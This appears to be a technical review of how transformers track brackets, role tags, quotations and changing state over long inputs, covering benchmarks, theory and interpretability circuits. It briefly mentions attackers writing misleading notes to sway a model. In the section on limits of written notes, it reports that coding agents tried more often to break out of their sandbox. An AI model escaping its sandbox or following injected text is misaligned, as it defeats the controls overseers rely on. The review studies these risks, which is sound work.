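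One-hop induction is the closest of these tasks to finding the latest role tag. The model has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and return the symbol that followed it. Small transformers learned this at every size, and 5 of the 27 combinations extended it from 32 symbols to 256. Chaining two lookups worked only at size 8, and chaining three never worked, although both are easy according to every theory that models attention to particular tokens.

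A model processing an email thread inside a tool output has to look up the role tag and also track the nested quotations, which takes counting or chained lookups. Doing both is awkward because, in these experiments, the two abilities extended to longer inputs under different encodings. A larger model may manage both, since it can use different heads for different purposes. None of the small models had to learn both tasks at once.

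### Four classes of state tracking

Matching brackets is a special case of state tracking, which means keeping a value correct as a sequence of inputs updates it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four classes by the kind of update they allow, and each class includes the one before it. Three of the classes have a counterpart in delimiter tracking.

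| Class | Update, as in a computer program | Scope problem in this class |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Set a value once: let x = 4 | Has a given marker occurred yet? |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite a value: x = 4, later x = 2 | Which role tag came last? Brackets of limited depth |
| Soluble | Change a value by an amount: x = x + 5 | Is the number of straight quotation marks odd? |
| General finite | Swap two variables | No common one |

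StateBench, the benchmark built on this hierarchy, tests whether a model can work out the final values of several variables from their starting values and a list of assignments. The researchers generate each problem in its hardest form, with swaps, and then replace the swaps with simpler updates to make the three easier versions. All four versions therefore have the same number of variables, with assignments in the same positions. Each problem comes with one correct answer and four wrong ones, so guessing scores 20%.

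The models had 275 million parameters and were trained on problems of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested on problems of up to 64,000. Transformers learned r-trivial and aperiodic problems well at the training lengths. Beyond 256 assignments, models without positional encoding deteriorated immediately, while models with RoPE stayed accurate up to about 2,500 assignments, roughly ten times the longest training length, before deteriorating. This happened even on r-trivial problems, which only require a model to remember something that never changes. On general finite problems, transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths.

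NoPE did best on brackets of a single type, where counting is enough, but it did worse than RoPE on this task, where a model has to find the most recent assignment to a variable.

RoPE models also did better on StateBench than any encoding did on brackets of limited depth. But the StateBench models trained on several billion tokens, the amount a common rule recommends for their size, while the longer-input bracket test used 8,192 short strings, or about 11 million tokens counting repetitions. The StateBench task, picking a final state out of five, is also much easier than the bracket task, naming every legal next token at 513 positions. So the gap is weak evidence that overwriting is easier to extend to longer inputs than nesting.

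These tests increase the number of updates, but a prompt can be very long and still contain few updates. For example, a conversation with six role tags and 200,000 tokens between them has only six. A model that fails after 2,500 assignments might track those six easily, or it might fail for a different reason, such as context dilution. A chat log with thousands of short turns is more similar to these tests.

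*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also reports results for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that can overwrite parts of its memory. The network stayed perfect on the three easier classes up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the training length. Hybrids that mix its layers with attention layers did almost as well. All the architectures were trained on the same data, so the transformers' failure is not due to the training data.

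### Separate solutions for separate lengths

If a transformer masters 256 updates but fails at 3,000, it may have learned separate solutions for different lengths instead of one reusable step. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* by measuring how much data a model needs.

The main task was to add up a sequence of numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number m. When m is 2, this is parity. The transformer had six layers and followed the design of GPT-2. Finding the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task, for each setting, took more than 200,000 training runs.

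When trained only on final answers, the transformer learned parity for sequences of up to ten numbers but not up to twenty. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, learned lengths of 2 to 20 from 64 examples. Transformers did much better when they wrote out the running total after each number, because they could then read their own earlier steps. With m = 5, a transformer that wrote out its steps needed 30 examples to learn sequences of exactly ten numbers and about 1,100 to learn every length from two to ten.

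Some increase is natural, since the second task is broader. The researchers therefore compared the joint training set with the total that separate models would need, one for each length:

sharing factor = (sum of the examples needed for each length separately) / (examples needed for all lengths together)

A factor above 1 means that training on one length helps with others. The transformer that wrote out its steps had a factor of 0.28, so a single model needed about three and a half times as much data as nine separate models combined. Learning one length apparently interfered with learning others. Transformers trained in other ways had factors close to 1 or below. Recurrent networks had factors far above 1 in the forms of training that suited them, and one type needed fewer examples as the maximum length grew, because longer sequences gave it more practice at the same step.

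One training arrangement used by Ebrahimi and colleagues gives an even stronger sign of separate solutions. They supplied training sequences in order of length, using every available sequence of one length before moving to the next. With m = 5 and a maximum length of ten, the transformer needed 2.4 million examples, which is close to the total number of different sequences of two to nine numbers (about 2.44 million). The model therefore seems to have learned length ten only once examples of that length began to appear, even though it had already trained on nearly every shorter sequence.

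The number of training examples needed also depended heavily on whether the model could write down its steps. For lengths up to twenty with m = 5, a transformer that wrote them out needed 1,700 examples. One that had to give the running total at each number, without reading back its earlier answers, needed two million. A language model that tracks quotations while it processes an email is like the second transformer, unless it first writes out where each quotation begins and ends.

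When the researchers tested the transformers at twice the training length, accuracy was near chance in every setting. This is weaker evidence than the data requirements, because models with GPT-2's design learn a separate vector for each position, and the vectors for positions beyond the training length were never trained. Tracking remainders is also harder than tracking brackets of limited depth. Remainders belong to the soluble class, in which every update changes the answer, whereas a completed pair of brackets leaves the depth unchanged.

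### Running the same layers repeatedly

If a transformer fails to learn a reusable step, its architecture can impose one. A looped transformer passes the text through the same block of layers again and again, so it can take more steps on longer inputs without extra parameters. If E holds the embedded input and F is the shared block, each pass computes

H(k) = F(H(k−1) + E), starting from H(0) = 0

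*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary transformers on a task where five people each hold a coloured ball and pairs of people swap balls. The models trained on problems with 2 to 10 swaps and had to predict who held which ball at the end. The looped models made one pass per swap. Each figure below is the share of problems with all five balls right, averaged over three runs.

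| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One looped layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Seven ordinary layers, similar computation | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Four looped layers, twice as wide | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Twelve ordinary layers, twice as wide | 38.1% | 0.0% |

Looping clearly lets models handle longer problems, but at 40 to 80 swaps every model was still close to chance. Extra passes at test time helped a little. In one model, 25% more passes raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but tripling the passes gave only 24.4%, and the model still failed on the longest problems. That result comes from a single training run.

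The benefit also depended on how the input was written. In the results above, each swap was a single token and the models had no positional encoding. When the researchers wrote each swap as a sentence of several tokens, the one-layer looped model could not learn the task at all without positional encoding. With a sinusoidal encoding, it solved the training lengths perfectly but got only 0.3% right at 11 to 19 swaps. The same encoding cut accuracy with single-token swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%.

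An encoding that repeated every few swaps was less harmful. With six looped layers, accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps averaged 27.3% when the encoding repeated every two swaps and 19.3% with no encoding, though the results of individual runs overlapped. When the encoding repeated every five swaps, accuracy fell to 2.9%.

The difference between single tokens and sentences resembles the difference between a role tag with its own reserved token and an XML tag that the tokenizer splits into pieces. A model has to assemble the XML tag before it can act on it, and Jung and colleagues note that their models don't have to do that kind of work when each swap is a single token. However, their experiment involves no delimiters, and swapping belongs to the hardest of the four classes. The two-layer construction shows that brackets of limited depth don't need a number of steps that grows with the text, so looping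 may matter less for them.

### From small models to pretrained ones

Experiments like these show which solutions training tends to find when the data contain only the task, but they are a poor guide to how large pretrained models behave. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers learned to tell whether a string of bits has a majority of ones, and to return the item at a given position, but the pretrained models they tested failed at both tasks by size 128. However, the pretrained models could tell whether a list contained a given connection, which small transformers failed to learn when trained only on final answers.

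None of the pretrained models tested (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) passed any of the four bracket tasks at 128 pairs, though Gemini did not take the limited-depth test with two bracket types. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the suite up to size 128, but brackets were among the exceptions. Altabaa and colleagues think the answer format is the likely cause. For a string of 128 pairs, the model has to write out 257 separate lists of legal tokens, and one error makes the whole answer wrong, so a model could follow the nesting well enough for any practical purpose and still fail.

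StateBench requires much shorter answers, and pretrained models do better on it. Four recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems even though they had to produce the final values themselves. Aperiodic problems include tracking the latest role tag. On soluble and general finite problems, the same models dropped to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

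Two smaller open models with seven billion parameters, one an ordinary transformer and the other a hybrid with recurrent layers, did worse. They reached only about 90% on aperiodic problems and got worse as the inputs grew. The hybrids trained directly on the task had been nearly perfect at lengths up to 64,000 assignments, so recurrent layers gave less of an advantage after ordinary pretraining. The two models also did much better on the same sequence of updates when it was worded like a familiar long-context test than when it was worded as changes to spreadsheet cells.

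## Pretrained models on long inputs

No published test appears to measure bracket matching in pretrained models at tens of thousands of tokens. Altabaa and colleagues tested commercial models on strings of at most 128 pairs. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) asked models of up to 70 billion parameters whether strings were correctly nested, but the strings had at most 500 symbols. For longer inputs, the best evidence comes from tests in which models track some other kind of state through a series of updates.

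### State tracking up to 512,000 tokens

Most long-context benchmarks test recall, where the answer is written somewhere in the text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) introduces six tasks in which the model must work out the answer from many updates.

| Task | What the text contains | What the model must give |
|---|---|---|
| Cups | Swaps of cups on 100 tables | The positions of three balls on one table |
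| Coins | Coins added, removed and swapped between piles | The number of coins in three piles |
| Order book | Buy orders, sell orders and cancellations | How much of a new order would trade, and at what price |
| Model development | Goals and a log of commands already run | A next command that advances a given goal |
| Code tracking | Source files, then months of changes to them | Three to five lines of the final code |
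| Commit order | A series of code changes | The two changes that are in the wrong order |

The order book task is the closest to nested scope. An order stays open until another order fills it or its owner cancels it, so the model must track which orders are still open. Unlike brackets, orders don't have to close in the reverse of the sequence in which they opened. Code tracking is closer to finding the latest role tag, because later changes overwrite earlier ones.

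Yen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 512,000 tokens, with medium reasoning effort and 50 problems per task. The models scored nearly perfectly on recall. On the cups, coins and order book tasks, they often did no better than a naive baseline, such as guessing positions at random or giving each pile's starting number of coins.

Scores decline as inputs grow longer, up to 128,000 tokens. To average over tasks, the researchers expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the task's mean across all 30 models and six lengths.

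| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, base model | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning model | 0.97 | −0.48 | −0.93 |
| Naive baseline | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The three commercial models started with nearly equal scores. By 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol was still 1.68 above the baseline, but Gemini 3.5 Flash was only 0.92 above.

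Two variations of the tasks suggest that models don't work through the updates in order. When the researchers listed the order book's events from latest to earliest, scores mostly changed by less than three percentage points. The coins task mixes additions and removals, which give the same total in any order, with swaps, whose effect depends on when they happen. When the researchers raised the share of swaps from 10% to 90%, scores on short inputs fell by as much as half.

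*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* measures the share of steps at which changing a value could change the final answer. This share helps to explain why newer models handle overwriting on long inputs but not harder updates. Its median is 8% for overwriting problems and 76% for problems in which variables change by an amount. In an overwriting problem, a model can ignore nearly everything except the last assignment to each variable. Samples from CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, cluster at both extremes, so ordinary code contains both kinds of problem.

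### How many dependent updates fit in one pass

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, trace the difficulty to the direction in which information can move. Suppose each new state depends on the one before it:

state(t) = f(state(t−1), input(t))

Each layer of a transformer takes its input from the layer below, at the same and earlier positions. If the model computes state(1) in layer 1, it can compute state(2) no earlier than layer 2 and state(3) no earlier than layer 3. A model with 50 layers can therefore make only about 50 dependent updates, however long the text is. Running the same layers several times raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

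The argument also applies to short texts. If a model detects only in layer 20 that a quotation has closed, the lower layers process the following words without that information. Mozer and colleagues cite an experiment on the ambiguous word "bank" in which Gemma 2 9B identified the right meaning only in its upper layers. The lower layers therefore lacked that meaning when processing later words, which led to wrong answers.

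The limit applies only if the model has to make the updates one at a time. Often a single function g can compute the final state from all the inputs together:

state(t) = g(state(0), input(1), …, input(t))

Finding the latest role tag works this way, and so does computing depth.

Other updates can be merged in stages. Any two swaps of five cups amount to one of 120 possible rearrangements. A model can merge neighbouring swaps, then merge the neighbouring results, and so on. Each round halves the number of items, so a million updates take 20 rounds instead of a million sequential steps. Mozer and colleagues cite Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a transformer can recognise any language a machine with fixed memory can, if its number of layers is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Training can also produce such a method, at least in models trained only on this kind of task.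 In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to track the order of objects through a series of swaps, and one of the two methods the models learned closely resembles merging in stages.

Stretches of brackets are especially easy to merge. After matched pairs in a stretch cancel, only closers followed by openers remain. For example, ) ( [ ] ( reduces to ) ( (. With two bracket types and a depth limit of three, at most three closers and three openers remain, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible summaries. The depth-limit argument therefore doesn't rule out tracking nested quotations through a long document, and the two-layer networks described earlier confirm that it is possible.

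Pretrained models may not use such a method. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects and a question about one box. They then trained simple classifiers on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token before the answer. Classifiers trained to detect whether an object was in the box asked about were nearly 90% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. But those trained to identify which box each mentioned object was in were less than 30% accurate.

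The model therefore seems to have gathered the relevant facts only after the question identified them. The box's states also did not appear in chronological order from lower to higher layers, as they would if the model applied the updates one by one. The researchers also found that the model handled removal with a tag that suppresses the object's name everywhere, not just for one box, and they used this to correctly predict errors the model made.

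A model can answer a question at the end of a prompt by gathering the relevant facts when it reaches the question. This approach suits scope less well, because a model is supposed to treat quoted instructions differently as soon as it processes them, and no question prompts it to check whether they are quoted. The evidence is limited, though, because CodeLlama-13B is an old and fairly small model and the task involved tracking objects in boxes rather than delimiters.

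### What written reasoning adds

A model that writes out its reasoning gets around the depth limit because each token it writes becomes input to the lowest layer in the next pass. If the model writes "two quotations open", a result from the top layer becomes available to the bottom layer, and the next update can start from it. Later passes can also attend to the written text.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that training can produce this behaviour. They studied a one-layer transformer with no positional encoding, trained on problems made of short clauses, such as b = −a and a = −1, which together give b = 1. The model writes the value of one variable at a time, and at each step it must retrieve its latest answer and the next clause.

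How far the method extends depends on the updates. Huang and colleagues proved that when exactly one update leads from any given state to any other, a model trained on short examples also solves much longer ones. In their other case, each update rearranges several items, and many updates move a given item to the same place. The trained model then solves problems only up to a constant multiple of its training length, because irrelevant clauses draw some of its attention away from the right one. Training the model on its own solutions removes this limit by doubling the length it can handle at each stage.

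Straight quotation marks belong to the easier case because each mark switches the state between "inside" and "outside". Small transformers couldn't learn this parity problem from final answers, but a model that writes out its steps should extend well to longer inputs. The theorem requires every update to be reversible, so it doesn't cover role tags, where a new tag erases the previous role, or brackets of limited depth. It also concerns a one-layer model trained only on these problems.

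In practice, longer reasoning has not been enough. Yen and colleagues gave open reasoning models budgets of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens on inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Scores sometimes rose as the budget increased to 16,000 tokens, then levelled off. The budget should have been ample for the cups task. At about a dozen tokens per swap, a 128,000-token problem contains some 10,700 swaps, but only about 107 concern the table in question. A model could copy out just those and update the positions after each in a few thousand tokens. Instead, many models tried to step through every swap. One Qwen model had reached entry 817 in its list when its budget ran out.

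### Notes placed before a second reading

Notes written after a text can't change how the model processed that text. *Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, 2026) tests having the model read the text again with its notes in front, and motivates this with a proof about memory. Suppose a processor reads a series of updates once and must report the final state, one of m possibilities. It needs only log₂ m bits to store the current state if it is given the starting state before the updates. If it is given the starting state afterward, it must store what the updates would do to every possible starting state, which takes m·log₂ m bits in the worst case.

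For the 15 possible stacks with two bracket types and a depth limit of three, this means 4 bits versus 59. But the 59-bit worst case assumes that updates can change the stack in any way. Bracket updates have only 225 possible summaries, so 8 bits are enough even if the starting stack comes last. The proof is therefore a weak reason to expect notes to help with brackets in particular.

Each model first attempted every problem five times, and the researchers collected its reasoning as notes. They then placed the notes before or after the long text in a new prompt, with the question always at the end. GraphWalks is a long list of connections between points in a network. In one version, the model must find all points with a connection to a given point, and in the other, it must search outwards from that point. In MRCR, the model must give the reply to one particular request in a long conversation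 with several similar ones. The last test has 20 questions about a novel of 400,000 to 700,000 tokens. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on the first attempt, with notes after the text, and with notes before it.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | Qwen 3.7 Max | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks, direct connections, 256K | 29.2 / 43.0 / 81.8 | 60.8 / 71.0 / 96.4 | 66.4 / 83.2 / 100.0 |
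| GraphWalks, search, 256K | 31.6 / 41.8 / 58.8 | 60.0 / 60.4 / 63.8 | 55.8 / 60.0 / 63.4 |
| MRCR, 256K | 53.8 / 66.6 / 76.2 | 79.8 / 84.0 / 88.4 | 40.2 / 40.0 / 61.2 |
| MRCR, 512K | 45.4 / 49.4 / 52.6 | 36.2 / 40.4 / 46.8 | 42.6 / 44.6 / 55.4 |
| Novel | 60.0 / 71.0 / 73.0 | 37.0 / 49.0 / 51.0 | 43.0 / 65.0 / 66.0 |

Putting the notes before the text worked better in every comparison in the table, though by only one or two points on the novel. Further tests with DeepSeek on direct connections show where the gain comes from. Repeating the question before the text raised accuracy from 29.2% to 53.0%, and giving the whole prompt twice raised it to 50.0%. So knowing what to look for and reading twice both help, but neither comes near 81.8%. With the notes alone, the model scored 43.8%, about the same as with the notes after the text, so the text seems to have added almost nothing when the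 notes came last.

These results suggest that delimiters work better when they come early. An opening tag precedes everything in its scope, so the model can use it while processing each word inside. A phrase such as "the above is a quotation" comes after the words it describes, so the model can't use it this way unless it processes the text again.

However, Yen and colleagues classify both GraphWalks and MRCR as recall tests. In GraphWalks, no line changes the meaning of an earlier one, and the connections could be listed in any order. The experiments therefore show that early notes help a model search through fixed facts. Nobody has yet shown that such notes help it track delimiters or facts that change.

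### Limits of written notes

A model could in theory note every delimiter in a document, then reread the document with the notes placed before it. At ten tokens per note, a million-token thread with 10,000 delimiters would need 100,000 tokens of notes, more than the 65,536-token output budget that Zou and Tang list for GLM-5.2. Rereading also adds delay and cost, and the software can reuse less of its earlier computation because the start of the prompt has changed.

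The notes can also be wrong. To write down the depth at some point, the model first has to find the right delimiters in the long text, which is the task the notes were supposed to make easier. One wrong update makes every later depth wrong, unless the model catches the error. The model may also fail to use a correct note. In a guessing game described by Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 3, with reasoning switched on, wrote down 42 as its secret number but replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

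Notes are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and Zou and Tang put plain-text markers around each set, so their method gives the model another scope to track. If a document contains text that resembles such notes, the model has to tell the two apart, and confusing them can lower its accuracy. When Zou and Tang gave DeepSeek notes from unrelated problems, its accuracy on direct connections fell from 29.2% to 14.2%. Those notes came from the model's own work on other problems, whereas an attacker would word them to mislead. Zou and Tang also report that in later work on coding agents, placing notes first made models try more often to break out of their sandbox, the restricted environment in which they run. They suggest that the method may give more weight to risky ideas in the notes.

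Yen and colleagues told models not to use code because they wanted to measure what the models could do unaided. For some documents, a model that can run code would do better to call a parser. An ordinary parser can match every brace in a valid JSON file of a million tokens without error. A parser helps much less with an email thread in which people quote each other with indents, stray quotation marks or nothing but "she wrote".

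## Circuits that count and close brackets

A test score shows whether a model matched its brackets, but not how it did so. The method matters for long texts because two methods that work equally well on short inputs can fail at very different lengths. To find the method, researchers examine the model's weights and activations. They call the parts that carry out a particular task a circuit. Circuits are hard to isolate in ordinary models because each neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated computations.

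Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style transformers with most weights forced to zero, leaving few enough connections for a person to trace. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code, with a context of only 256 tokens in most experiments. For each of 20 small tasks, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well.

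### Closing a string by copying

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark consists of two neurons and one attention head.

The neurons are near the start of the model and compute two numbers at each token. The first, the quote detector, is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. The second, the quote type, is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. The attention head, in a much later layer, uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is constant, so the opening mark gets the highest score from every later position, and the head copies the mark's type to the end of the text. A positive result favours a double mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

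Nine connections carry out this computation. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), they can do the task without the rest of the model, and the model fails if they are deleted.

The circuit doesn't have to solve the parity problem that makes straight quotation marks hard, because the opener and closer in the test examples are different tokens, as they are for brackets. Each string comes right after an opening parenthesis, and the tokenizer joins that parenthesis and the opening quotation mark into one token. It also joins the closing mark with the closing parenthesis.

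On ordinary Python code, the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, so it indicates which kind of string, if any, each token is in. Gao and colleagues chose this circuit as an unusually clean example. None of its nine connections resets the signal after a string closes, so the model presumably uses others for that.

A dense model seems to use a similar method. The researchers trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of a four-layer dense model. They changed the sparse model's activations for quote type from double to single and applied the translated change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

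### Counting depth by averaging

In another task, the model must end a flat list with one closing bracket and a nested list with two. The circuit for this task measures nesting depth instead of locating a particular opening bracket.

It begins with a bracket detector, a number b(j) that is high if token j is an opening bracket and near zero otherwise. An attention head in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so all tokens get nearly the same score, and the head computes a plain average over the n tokens so far:

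a(n) = (b(1) + b(2) + … + b(n)) / n

A head in layer 4 then turns this average into a yes-or-no decision. It has an attention sink, an extra learned score s that competes with the tokens for attention but contributes no value. If T is the sum of e^(score) over all the tokens, the share of attention that reaches them is

T / (T + e^s)

The tokens get 0.7% of the attention when log T is five below s and 99.3% when it is five above, so the head works like a switch. A high average raises the scores, which turns the switch on and makes the model predict two closing brackets.

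This circuit is messier than the one for strings. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers simplified it by hand, for example by removing a layer-3 head that repeated the count. They are "reasonably confident" in this account, compared with "confident" in the one for strings.

The circuit also has a detector for opening brackets but none for closing ones, so the average reflects depth only until a list closes. Pruning removes whatever the task doesn't require, so the full model may subtract closing brackets elsewhere.

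### Context dilution

The average depends on the number of brackets and the length of the text. If b is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 at any other token, the circuit computes the following values.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Flat list after a stray opening bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |

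Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the circuit can misclassify the longer nested list as flat. No choice of threshold avoids this problem, called context dilution. With a threshold of 0.075, the circuit classifies flat lists correctly only if they have at least 14 tokens, and nested lists only if they have at most 26. A fixed threshold can separate one open bracket from two only over a twofold range of lengths. To separate four from five, the longest text can be only 25% longer than the shortest.

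Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model, with no parts removed, by making nested lists longer. As the lists grew to about 70 elements, the longest lists they plot, the depth signal fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.10 and the probability of the correct ending fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.2. Dense models of similar capability also made mistakes on long lists, so the weakness does not come from sparse training.

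The circuit also predicts the error in the last row of the table. When the researchers put a comment containing an unmatched opening bracket before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. Python ignores comments, so a model that tracked scope correctly would have ignored that bracket too.

A start token, like the one in Hayakawa and Sato's network, can correct for dilution. Its average over n tokens is 1/n, so dividing the average for two brackets, 2/n, by 1/n gives 2 at any length, up to rounding error. But the result is still 2 if one of the brackets is a stray one in a comment. To exclude that bracket, the model has to determine its scope before counting it.

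These models are tiny by commercial standards, and larger ones have many more heads to correct an average. But the experiment shows that training can produce the kind of averaging whose limits Hahn's theorem describes, and that this averaging can fail within a few hundred tokens.

### Copying in longer texts

Copying from one marker weakens much more slowly with length. Suppose the marker's score is higher than that of every other token by g, and the others all have equal scores. The marker's share of the attention is then

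α = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

An averaging head has g = 0. The table compares it with a copying head for which g = 12.

| Tokens | Copying head | Averaging head |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| 20,000 | 89% | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 14% | 0.0001% |

With a gap of g = 16, the marker would still receive 90% of the attention in a context of a million tokens. The gap needed to maintain that share grows only with the logarithm of the context length.

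Another advantage of the string circuit is that its answer depends on the sign of the copied value. If other tokens contribute almost nothing, a positive value diluted to 14% of its size is still positive, and later layers can amplify it. The depth circuit's answer depends on the size of the signal, which dilution changes.

Copying still depends on finding the right marker. Because the string circuit's query is constant, an opening mark from an earlier string can score as high as the current one, and if the two are of different types, their values partly cancel. In a file with many strings, the circuit therefore has to attend more to recent tokens. Gao and colleagues found keys in their models that grow steadily through the text, which produces this effect. The term j/n has the same effect in the theoretical head for role tags, but recency alone isn't enough for nested scopes.

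Small transformers can also learn to find the matching opening bracket in nested text. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained models with two layers and one head per layer on strings with 20 types of bracket and depth up to ten. At closing brackets, the second layer of their widest models put 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. In versions trained on harder strings, blocking that attention link lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points on pairs at least ten tokens apart, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points.

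Sharma and colleagues could also decode the depth from the models' activations. Removing that signal did not reduce accuracy on the harder strings, but further interventions suggested that the second layer uses depth to select the opening bracket. Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction combines counting and lookup in the same way.

Models can also chain two lookups. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head searches for that name and copies the type. The first lookup is easier in this task than in the chained lookups that Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers mostly failed to learn, because the name is right next to the value. Identifying the author of a quotation takes similar steps, since the model has to find the opening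 mark and then the name attached to it.

### Components that disagree

In larger models, many parts contribute to the choice of closing bracket, and they often favour different answers. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examined seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt was a line of Python with one to four open parentheses. The tokenizers have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model had to choose the token that closed them all. All seven models were perfect with one or two parentheses, but most did badly with three or four, and the four GPT-2 models scored 0% with four.

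A model's score for each token is roughly a sum of contributions from its attention heads and neurons:

score(token) = c₁(token) + c₂(token) + c₃(token) + …

Rai and colleagues measured which of the four tokens each component favoured. Few components were reliable, and most of those were reliable on only one of the four tasks, which differ in the number of parentheses. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 27 reached 70% accuracy on one task, six on two tasks and one on all four. That last head was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. Rai and colleagues call components that work across tasks sound and the others faulty, and they attribute the model's errors to faulty components outweighing sound ones.

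Some neurons are faulty because of how they are built. A neuron adds a fixed pattern to the tokens' scores, multiplied by a positive or negative number that depends on the input. One CodeLlama neuron has the single parenthesis near the bottom of its pattern and both the triple and the quadruple near the top. A negative multiplier favours the single, but the neuron can't favour the quadruple without also favouring the triple.

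The repair amplifies the sound components. Suppose they add 3 to the correct token's score, while the faulty components add 1 to the correct token's score and 5 to a wrong token's. The wrong token wins by 5 to 4. Multiplying the sound components' contribution by 1.5 raises the correct token's score to 5.5, so it wins instead.

Rai and colleagues multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying five heads raised accuracy on the three-parenthesis task from 0% to 100%, and amplifying ten raised accuracy on the four-parenthesis task to about 100%. With up to 60 heads amplified, all the models reached about 100% on every task, except GPT-2 Small on the four-parenthesis task, a failure the researchers could not explain. Amplifying neurons instead of heads helped little.

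Amplifying 20 heads did little harm to general coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, CodeLlama solved one fewer problem, Pythia-6.9b one more and Llama2-7b nine more.

The repair shows that the models already had the information they needed, but it is not evidence that the method would fix brackets in real programs. Test prompts with the same number of parentheses differed only in a three-digit number, so the researchers selected and tested the heads on the same four code patterns. They acknowledge that the synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit.

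All these prompts were also very short. CodeLlama's best head attended mainly to the first function name with an open parenthesis, while an unreliable head spread its attention over the prompt. If faulty components often average over the prompt, they would become less accurate on longer texts, while components that locate an opener would lose less accuracy. Rai and colleagues did not vary prompt length, so this is only a conjecture.

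### How circuits can mislead

A model can have several sets of components that are each enough for the same task. In Pythia-6.9b, Rai and colleagues got about 100% accuracy by amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads. A researcher who found one of these sets could easily mistake it for the whole mechanism.

Wen and colleagues showed that attention patterns are an equally poor guide, even in transformers trained only on brackets. They proved that a two-layer transformer can generate bounded-depth Dyck strings of any length with uniform attention, which is the same whatever the brackets are. The model doesn't need a head that attends to the latest unmatched opener, the pattern that would suggest a stack.

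Such a network works if the two brackets of every matched pair cancel each other out. Suppose the text so far contributes a vector v, and someone inserts m matched pairs that each contribute a vector u. After layer normalization, the result is

(v + m·u) / |v + m·u|

If u is not zero, this approaches u / |u| as m grows, and all information about v disappears, including the type of the bracket still open. So u must be zero. Many attention patterns, including uniform attention, meet this condition. Normalization also counteracts dilution, because it restores the size of the signal left after the pairs cancel.

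Training produces this variety in practice. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points on strings with two bracket types and depth up to four. All were at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns had little in common. The average difference between two models was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns.

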